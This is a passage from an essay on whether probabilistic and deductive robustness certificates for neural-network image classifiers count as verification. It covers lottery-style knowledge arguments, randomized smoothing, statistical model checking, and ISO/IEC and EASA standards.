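4. But "b is not a witness" is like "this ticket will lose" in a lottery where a player draws a number and wins if it is a witness. Her only evidence for it is probabilistic.

Most philosophers deny that someone can know from the long odds alone that her lottery ticket will lose. If she knew, she could state flatly that it will lose, and she would have no reason to keep it until the draw. The same seems true even when nobody is likely to win. Keith DeRose imagines a billionaire who gives out a million numbered tickets and draws one number from 100 million. There is a 99% chance that nobody wins, but a ticket holder still doesn't seem to know that she has lost.

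Hamami illustrates the argument with an urn. A person knows that either every ball in it is white or more than three-quarters are black. She draws k balls, replacing each one, and all are white. If she can know from this that every ball is white, she can deduce that the next ball will not be black. With 25 draws, the chance of drawing only white balls from a mostly black urn is below one in 10¹⁵. Hamami still expects readers to deny that the person knows the colour of the next ball.

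Paseau (2023) takes the opposite side in *Non-deductive justification in mathematics*. A ticket holder has the same evidence whether her ticket will win or lose, but the evidence from a primality test would be different if the number were composite, because the test would almost certainly have found a witness. Easwaran also thinks that this difference puts the test in a better position than a lottery, but he does not say whether it is enough for knowledge.

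Hamami answers that the difference holds for "n is prime" but not for what follows from it. If the test had been unlucky and some number b were a witness, the person would still believe that b is not a witness. She also knows beforehand that the test must sometimes be wrong. Like a winning lottery ticket, an unlucky run would need no special explanation. On this view, she can know at most that n is very probably prime.

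Paseau has broader reasons for thinking that mathematical knowledge doesn't require proof. He considers well-known theories of knowledge, such as those that require a reliable method or a belief that could not easily have been false, and argues that each either allows knowledge without proof or does not cover mathematics. In *Deductive Theories and Non-Deductive Knowledge*, he adds that proof could be the best way to know a mathematical claim without being the only way. Similarly, seeing that a guest is absent from a wedding may be the best way to find out, but several reliable reports can also give knowledge of her absence.

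Hamami's argument may prove too much. Computer memory occasionally suffers random faults, so someone who knows a theorem from a computer proof could deduce that no such fault corrupted the result, which also looks like a lottery proposition. Hamami could reply that a memory fault, unlike an unlucky draw, calls for an explanation. Knowledge would then depend on the kind of error a person is exposed to, not on how likely it is. That may be right about the word "know", but it gives an engineer little reason to prefer the more likely kind of error.

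The argument needs some adjustment for smoothing because it applies directly only when the test's conclusion implies something about the outcome of each draw, as "n is prime" implies that no candidate is a witness. "g keeps its label within distance R" doesn't imply anything about each draw, since some noisy copies of x may receive another label even when the certificate is true. But the user also knows that the program issued a certificate. If she knew that the certificate was true, she could deduce that her run was not one of the runs that produce a false certificate, and her only evidence for that is the error level. A follower of Hamami would therefore say that she knows only that g is very probably robust.

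This restricts what a manufacturer may assert more than what anyone may do. Hamami limits his conclusion to knowledge and allows that a person may rationally accept, or justifiably believe, a result that rests on a random test. If he is right, the manufacturer should not state without qualification that the smoothed classifier is robust at this image, but can state that a procedure with an error level of 10⁻⁹ certified it as robust there. A regulator needs to know the error level anyway to decide whether to approve the system.

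De Toffoli (2025), in *Mathematical Justification without Proof*, holds that certain faulty arguments can justify belief in a mathematical claim if the people concerned take them to be correct proofs, but that only arguments put forward as proofs can justify such belief. On that view, someone who relied on a faulty proof from a verifier might be justified, while someone who relied on a sound smoothing certificate presumably would not be, at least in the mathematical sense. Yet the sound certificate seems a better basis for deciding whether a car is safe.

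### Whether a false claim must show up in the samples

Rabin's primality test is convincing because, if a number is composite, at least three-quarters of the candidates the test can draw will show that it is, so a few random draws are very likely to reveal this. Other sampling methods can be judged by the same measure, the smallest share of possible draws that must count against a claim if it is false.

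For smoothing, the theorem about Gaussian noise supplies this minimum. It guarantees that if the label's vote share at x is 84.1% or more, g keeps that label everywhere within a distance σ of x. So if g does change its label within that distance, at least 15.9% of noisy copies of x must vote against the original label. The program can detect these votes without finding an image that changes g's label, even if such images are extremely rare near x. The theorem thus reduces a claim about every change within the radius to a claim about one vote share, which the program can bound by sampling.

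No such theorem supports testing the original network f by sampling inputs from the ball around x. A single adversarial example makes the claim of local robustness false, even if it is the only one among the 3^50,176 one-step variants of the grey image.

| Claim under test | Draws that go against it if it is false | Clean draws needed for an error level of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| n is prime | at least 75% | 5 |
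| g keeps its label within σ | at least 15.9% | 40 |
| g keeps its label within 3σ | at least 0.13% | about 5,100 |
| f's violation rate is at most 1 in 1,000 | more than 0.1% | 6,905 |
| f keeps its label throughout the ball | possibly 1 in 3^50,176 | more than anyone could draw |

Sampling can support a bound on the violation rate, such as one in a thousand, because a network that exceeds the bound will on average fail on more than one draw in a thousand. But such a bound is a weaker claim than robustness, and a run with no failures is almost no evidence that the network is robust. A clean run of 100,000 draws is only about 1.1 times as likely for a robust network as for one that fails on one input in a million, whereas five passes of Rabin's test are at least 1,024 times as likely for a prime as for a composite number.

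Smoothing differs from Rabin's test in what a single unfavorable result proves. One witness proves that n is composite, but the smoothed classifier g can be robust even if some votes dissent, so the program has to count votes. It may abstain even when the claim of robustness is true, whereas a prime passes every round of Rabin's test.

Sampling the ball is more like checking cases of Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Computers have checked every case up to about 4 × 10¹⁸. Easwaran does not count this as a probabilistic proof, because nobody can say how likely the checked cases would be to pass if the conjecture were false, since there might be just one exception.

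Paseau nevertheless thinks that Goldbach's conjecture is well supported, partly because the cases already checked seem to be the hardest. The number of ways to write an even number as a sum of two primes tends to rise as the number grows, and above 100,000 there seem to be at least 500 ways, so an exception is most likely among small numbers. Failed attacks on neural networks can be defended as evidence in a similar way. An attack that follows the gradient searches where the margin looks smallest, so its failure is better evidence of robustness than the same number of random draws that find no error. But mathematicians have a heuristic argument, based on how primes thin out, for where exceptions to the conjecture would lie. Nobody has a comparable argument for ordinary deep networks, and stronger attacks have repeatedly found adversarial examples that earlier ones missed.

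## Whether certifying a narrow property counts as verification

A robustness certificate can be correct and still prove too little to make a network secure. Cullen and colleagues make the strongest case for this view. A certified radius is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest input that the network labels differently, but researchers often describe it as a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. The two descriptions match only if the network labels the certified input correctly, and once the network is in use, nobody has the correct label to check against. The difference is easy to overlook in research papers because their test images come with correct labels.

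Suppose an attacker alters a photograph of a stop sign until the network reads it as a speed limit sign. If the altered image lies well inside the region that the network labels "speed limit", a program can truthfully certify that small changes will not bring back the label "stop". A certificate is therefore no evidence that an image is untampered. Adversarial examples may tend to have smaller certified radii, because they often lie close to a boundary between labels, but Cullen and colleagues call this a heuristic with no theoretical backing.

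A classifier can be certified as robust even if it is usually wrong. For example, a classifier might ignore its input and give one particular label 75% of the time. Its smoothed version returns that label for every image, and the theorem certifies a radius of 0.67σ around each one. A classifier that always returns "cat" would likewise get a deductive certificate of any radius. On a test set with ten equally common classes, both would be right 10% of the time. Certified robust accuracy would show this, but calculating it requires the correct labels.

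A certificate for a received image shows that any attack smaller than the certified radius did not change the label, though it doesn't show whether an attack took place. Cullen and colleagues therefore overstate their case when they conclude that the only reliable information a user gets is the absence of a certificate. They accept that the label is safe from an attacker with a known limit. Their argument is stronger when the user has no reason to assume such a limit, since an attacker who can replace the whole photograph has no limit.

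Cullen and colleagues warn that certificates can help attackers. An attacker who can see the certified radius knows that no input within that radius gets a different label, and can start searching just beyond it. They therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. This conflicts with publishing certificates so that sceptics can check them.

### Inputs without a certificate

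A certificate covers one ball around one input, and a network in use constantly receives new inputs. These balls are small compared with the usual distances between photographs. If sensor noise makes each pixel of the grey image differ by about two brightness steps between two shots of a still scene, the shots are about 1.8 apart in ℓ2 distance, so a certificate of radius 1 for the first shot does not cover the second.

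Any claim about how often a network will be certifiably robust on new images is statistical, even if each certificate is deductive. Suppose a perfect verifier certifies 49% of 500 randomly chosen test images. With 95% confidence, the share of all images from the same source that it would certify is between about 45% and 53%. The test gives no such range for images from another source.

A user can avoid this inference by certifying each image as it arrives, if there is time, or by proving a global property, which holds for all inputs. Cullen and colleagues describe classifiers that can abstain but never give different labels to two inputs within a distance ε of each other. A network with Lipschitz constant K can achieve this by abstaining whenever the gap between its two highest scores is at most √2·K·ε. If the gap at x is larger, no other label can have the highest score within a distance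 ε of x. This guarantee covers future images, but a classifier that gives every input the same label also satisfies it.

Deductive results can also strengthen a statistical claim about future inputs. Walker and Lomuscio (2024), in *Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results*, consider a region of inputs where a verifier has shown that the network is always right. If half of all future inputs will fall in this region, the user needs to test only the other half. If 6,905 random inputs from that other half all receive the right label, we can say with 99.9% confidence that the error rate there is below one in 1,000, so the overall error rate is below one in 2,000.

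Usually nobody knows what share of future inputs will fall in the verified region. For photographs, the share covered by small balls around test images is probably close to zero. Walker and Lomuscio assume the share is known and leave estimating it to later work. Their formula also seems too optimistic, because it ignores chance variation in how many test inputs fall in the region. If the region holds half of all inputs and the network is wrong on the rest, a bound with a stated error level of one in a million fails about nine times in a million.

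### Changes outside the ball

Many harmless changes to an image lie far outside any ball that current methods can certify. Moving a sharp vertical edge between black and white sideways by one pixel flips 224 pixels of the greyscale image from one colour to the other. A person would hardly notice, but the ℓ2 distance is about 15 and the ℓ∞ distance is the largest possible. A rotation of 5 degrees moves some pixels at the edge of the image by nearly ten places. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Xiao's group showing that robustness to small pixel changes does not imply robustness to spatial transformations such as rotation.

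An attacker can also exploit a mismatch between distances. Cullen and colleagues calculate how much protection a certificate for one distance gives against attacks measured by another. An ℓ2 certificate of radius r covers every ℓ∞ change up to r/√d, where d is the number of pixels. For the grey image, √d is 224, so an ℓ2 radius of 1 protects against changes of up to about 1.1 brightness steps in every pixel. An ℓ∞ certificate of radius 8/255 covers ℓ2 changes only up to 8/255, or about 0.03, because an attacker could put the whole change into one pixel.

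These gaps come from the choice of ball, and a verifier can use a different set of changes. Part 2 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), an international standard on formal methods, gives the example of requiring a photograph of a car to keep its label under every rotation of up to 5 degrees. A statistical method could test randomly drawn angles instead. Either kind of certificate would still cover only the changes specified in advance.

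None of these limits depends on whether a certificate is deductive or statistical. A perfect verifier would remove the sampling error of smoothing, but it would not correct a wrong label, extend the certificate to future images or make it cover rotations that fall outside the ℓ2 ball. A road test has the opposite weakness, because a thousand hours of driving gives uncertain evidence about a broad property, the rate of failures per hour. Hu and colleagues object to uncertain inference, while Cullen and colleagues object to narrow properties, so answering one objection does not answer the other.

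### Verification and validation

Software engineers usually answer the charge of narrowness by distinguishing verification from validation. Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, a precise statement of what the system must do, while validation checks whether the system is fit for its purpose. A German standard quoted in the survey by Wang and colleagues defines verification this way, as ensuring that an AI module is "built correctly according to its specification". On this definition, a program can verify local robustness even if local robustness is not enough to make a car safe.

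The specification can also be partial. A sorting program should return the items of a list in order, without losing any. Proving that the output is always in order verifies part of that specification. A program that always returned an empty list would pass, just as the constant classifier passes a test of local robustness. The proof would still rule out real faults in a serious sorting program. An engineer can exclude the empty list by also requiring the output to contain exactly the items in the input.

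For an image classifier, the missing requirement is a correct label, which nobody can write as a formula over pixels. In its standard, ISO/IEC therefore refers to "proxy specifications", properties that stand in for the behaviour the developer wants. ISO/IEC also notes that a stability test relies on knowing the correct output in advance. An aircraft collision-avoidance network is easier to specify because its inputs are quantities such as distances and speeds, so engineers can state what it should advise over whole ranges of situations.

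This reply justifies the word "verification", but Cullen and colleagues are more concerned about how people will understand certificates. To the argument that any certified improvement still helps security, they answer that calling the result a guarantee may lead users to neglect other defences. They call this "security theatre". Their case would be stronger with evidence of what users believe, and they call for research on it. Developers could meanwhile reduce the risk by always stating the property. For example, "certified to keep its label within an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 on 245 of 500 test images" is much harder to misread than "verified" on its own, which is misleading.

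### A precedent for verification by sampling

Computer scientists called a sampling-based method "verification" well before anyone certified a neural network. In model checking, a program examines every state that a model of a system can reach. In 2002, Håkan Younes and Reid Simmons proposed a statistical version for systems that behave partly at random, such as a server handling a queue of jobs. Their method runs many simulations and uses a statistical test to decide whether a property holds with at least a required probability. Researchers now call this statistical model checking.

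Suppose the specification requires a job to finish within ten seconds with probability at least 99%. No test can reliably distinguish 99% from 98.9999%, so the user chooses a margin on either side, for example from 98.5% to 99.5%. The program then compares these two values after each simulation, using a method that Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s:

1. Start with a ratio of 1.
2. If the job finishes in time, multiply the ratio by 0.985/0.995. If it is late, multiply by 0.015/0.005, which is 3.
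3. Stop and accept the system if the ratio falls to about 1/1,000. Stop and reject it if the ratio rises to about 1,000.

The ratio compares how likely the results would be if the true probability were 98.5% and if it were 99.5%. If the true probability is outside the margin, the program gives the wrong verdict at most about once in 1,000 runs. The program accepts after 684 successes if there are no failures, and each failure adds about 109 to the number of successes needed. It rejects if the first seven results are all failures.

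This is a good precedent for certifying violation rates, because both specifications contain a probability that sampling can estimate. The program by Li and colleagues, which returns YES, NO or NONE, works in much the same way. The precedent also supports smoothing, which uses samples to bound a vote share, but not a claim of local robustness based only on a run of samples without failures.

One objection to calling statistical certification "verification" is that its verdict can be wrong even if the software works perfectly, whereas an exhaustive model checker can calculate the required probability from the model without sampling error. ISO/IEC similarly says that statistical analysis can demonstrate a neural network's robustness, but that proving it requires formal analysis.

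Another objection is that some choices are not random. If an unknown scheduler decides the order of jobs, the system has no single probability of finishing on time until someone specifies how the scheduler behaves. Violation rates have the same problem when there is an attacker, because the attacker's choices do not follow the test distribution. Smoothing largely avoids this problem because the program draws the noise itself after the attacker has chosen the image.

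### Four criteria

People arguing over the word "verification" tend to conflate four requirements. The claim should name an explicit property, and the evidence should support the claim by a valid inference. The chance of a wrong verdict should have a known limit. The claim should also cover the classifier that will be deployed and the conditions it will run under. The table applies these criteria to the three statements that researchers call certificates.

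| Statement | Explicit property | Valid inference | Bounded error | Coverage of the object in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deductive certificate | Yes | Yes, if the verifier is sound | No sampling error, but bugs have no stated limit | Only if the proof allows for rounding in the deployed network |
| Smoothing certificate | Yes | Yes, with properly generated noise | Sampling error at most α, but bugs have no stated limit | Only if the user deploys the smoothed classifier |
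| Bound on the violation rate | Yes, if it names a distribution | Yes, with independent draws | Sampling error at most δ, but bugs have no stated limit | Only if the distribution matches real conditions |

All three can meet the first two criteria. A failed attack and a "true" result from SobolBox, the unsound competition entrant, meet only the first.

The requirement in the last column is the hardest to satisfy. Someone who certifies the smoothed classifier g and then deploys the base classifier f has certified the wrong classifier. Even when smoothing is deployed properly, PREDICT returns a label other than g's with probability up to α. If CERTIFY and PREDICT both use an error level of 0.001, the chance that at least one of them errs is up to 0.002.

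Whether a result counts as verification depends on the definition. If a verdict must be free of sampling error, only deductive results qualify. These include the deductive bounds on violation rates by Boetius and colleagues, so this definition does not require a claim about every input in the ball. If verification means checking an explicit property with a known limit on sampling error, all three statements qualify, each for its own property, but a bound on the violation rate does not verify local robustness. If verification means showing that a system is safe to use, which engineers would call validation, none qualifies.

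The broader definition seems preferable, as long as reports include the property and the error level. It matches how people already use the word, and it excludes failed attacks. Under the strict definition, no result called "verified" would have an unstated error level. But that definition would also cover a deductive certificate for a real-valued function that the deployed network does not match.

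### Standards and regulators

ISO/IEC's draft of Part 3 (2025), which covers statistical methods, comes close to the broader usage. It places statistical testing in the "verification and validation" stage of a system's life. Before testing, developers must define the conditions of use, list the disturbances they expect and justify a threshold. They must then test the disturbances separately where possible, and also in meaningful combinations. The draft recommends statistical tests after a move to new hardware or different arithmetic, to check that the network still meets its thresholds.

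One approach in the draft is to estimate a violation rate, for which it cites the splitting method of Webb and colleagues. The draft describes such approaches as "not sound", in contrast to formal methods, but adds that they can explore the entire input space and find counterexamples. The claim about the entire space needs qualifying, because sampling can draw from any part of the space but cannot test every point.

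A more serious gap is that the draft's rule for passing this test counts a network as robust if its violation rate is below a limit set in advance, but does not require a confidence level for the estimate. A developer who saw no failures in 100 draws could report an estimated rate of zero, which is below any limit, although that result is poor evidence that the true rate is even below 1%. The standard would be much stronger if it required a confidence bound below the limit. ISO/IEC has since registered a final draft of Part 3 for approval.

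Aviation authorities also accept a mixture of methods. *IPC Project ForMuLA*, by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace, describes a joint project that used formal methods, supported by statistical techniques, to check a deep network's stability, robustness and intended behaviour against objectives in EASA's guidance. The network estimates how much longer mechanical bearings in airborne equipment will last, and ground crews use its estimates to plan maintenance. It is a fairly low-risk first case because the network does not directly control an aircraft in flight.

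Regulators are still writing binding rules. In response to the European Union's AI Act, EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the proposal classifies systems by their authority and adjusts assurance requirements to their effect on safety. A second proposal would connect this framework to existing aviation rules. Industry is writing its own process standard, and SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a target publication date of June 2026. For road vehicles, SAE International's *Verification and Validation of AI/ML-Based Systems in Ground Vehicles* (2026) discusses general methods but imposes no mandatory requirements.

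The ISO/IEC documents and the EASA project treat formal and statistical evidence as complementary. The ISO/IEC draft lets the developer set the acceptable failure rate but requires the developer to justify it for the task and conditions. That is sensible for a general standard, but compliance alone does not show how reliable a network is. A buyer also needs to see the chosen failure rate and the reasons for it.

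### Settling the question for a given use

For a particular system, a developer and a regulator can avoid much of the argument over words by agreeing on a few points before any testing:

- which changes the system must withstand, and whether an attacker could choose them
- whether the claim concerns a fixed list of inputs, the average over future inputs or every input on arrival
- which classifier will run, and on what hardware and software
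- what failure rate and what chance of a false certificate they will accept

The acceptable failure rate depends on the rest of the system. Zhao stresses that safety is a property of a whole system, including its backups, fail-safes and human supervision. If an independent sensor catches 99% of misread signs, for example, the network can misread signs 100 times as often for the same overall risk. Safety standards such as IEC 61508 for industrial systems and DO-178C for aircraft software already set stricter requirements for more critical functions.

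We can partly determine by measurement whether the certified property is too narrow. A manufacturer of sign-reading cameras could photograph signs from a fixed position before and after real disturbances such as rain, dirt, stickers and fading, and calculate how many of the altered images fall within the certified balls. If 688 randomly chosen cases all did, we could say with 99.9% confidence that the balls cover at least 99% of such disturbances. If only one in twenty did, a more reliable verifier would help little, and the manufacturer should first write a better specification.

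Researchers could test the worry about false security by showing engineers and buyers a real certificate and asking whether it rules out a wrong label, an image that someone has already altered, or a rotated sign. If many said yes, Cullen and colleagues would be right that the word "certified" is itself a risk, and developers would need to change how they present the results.
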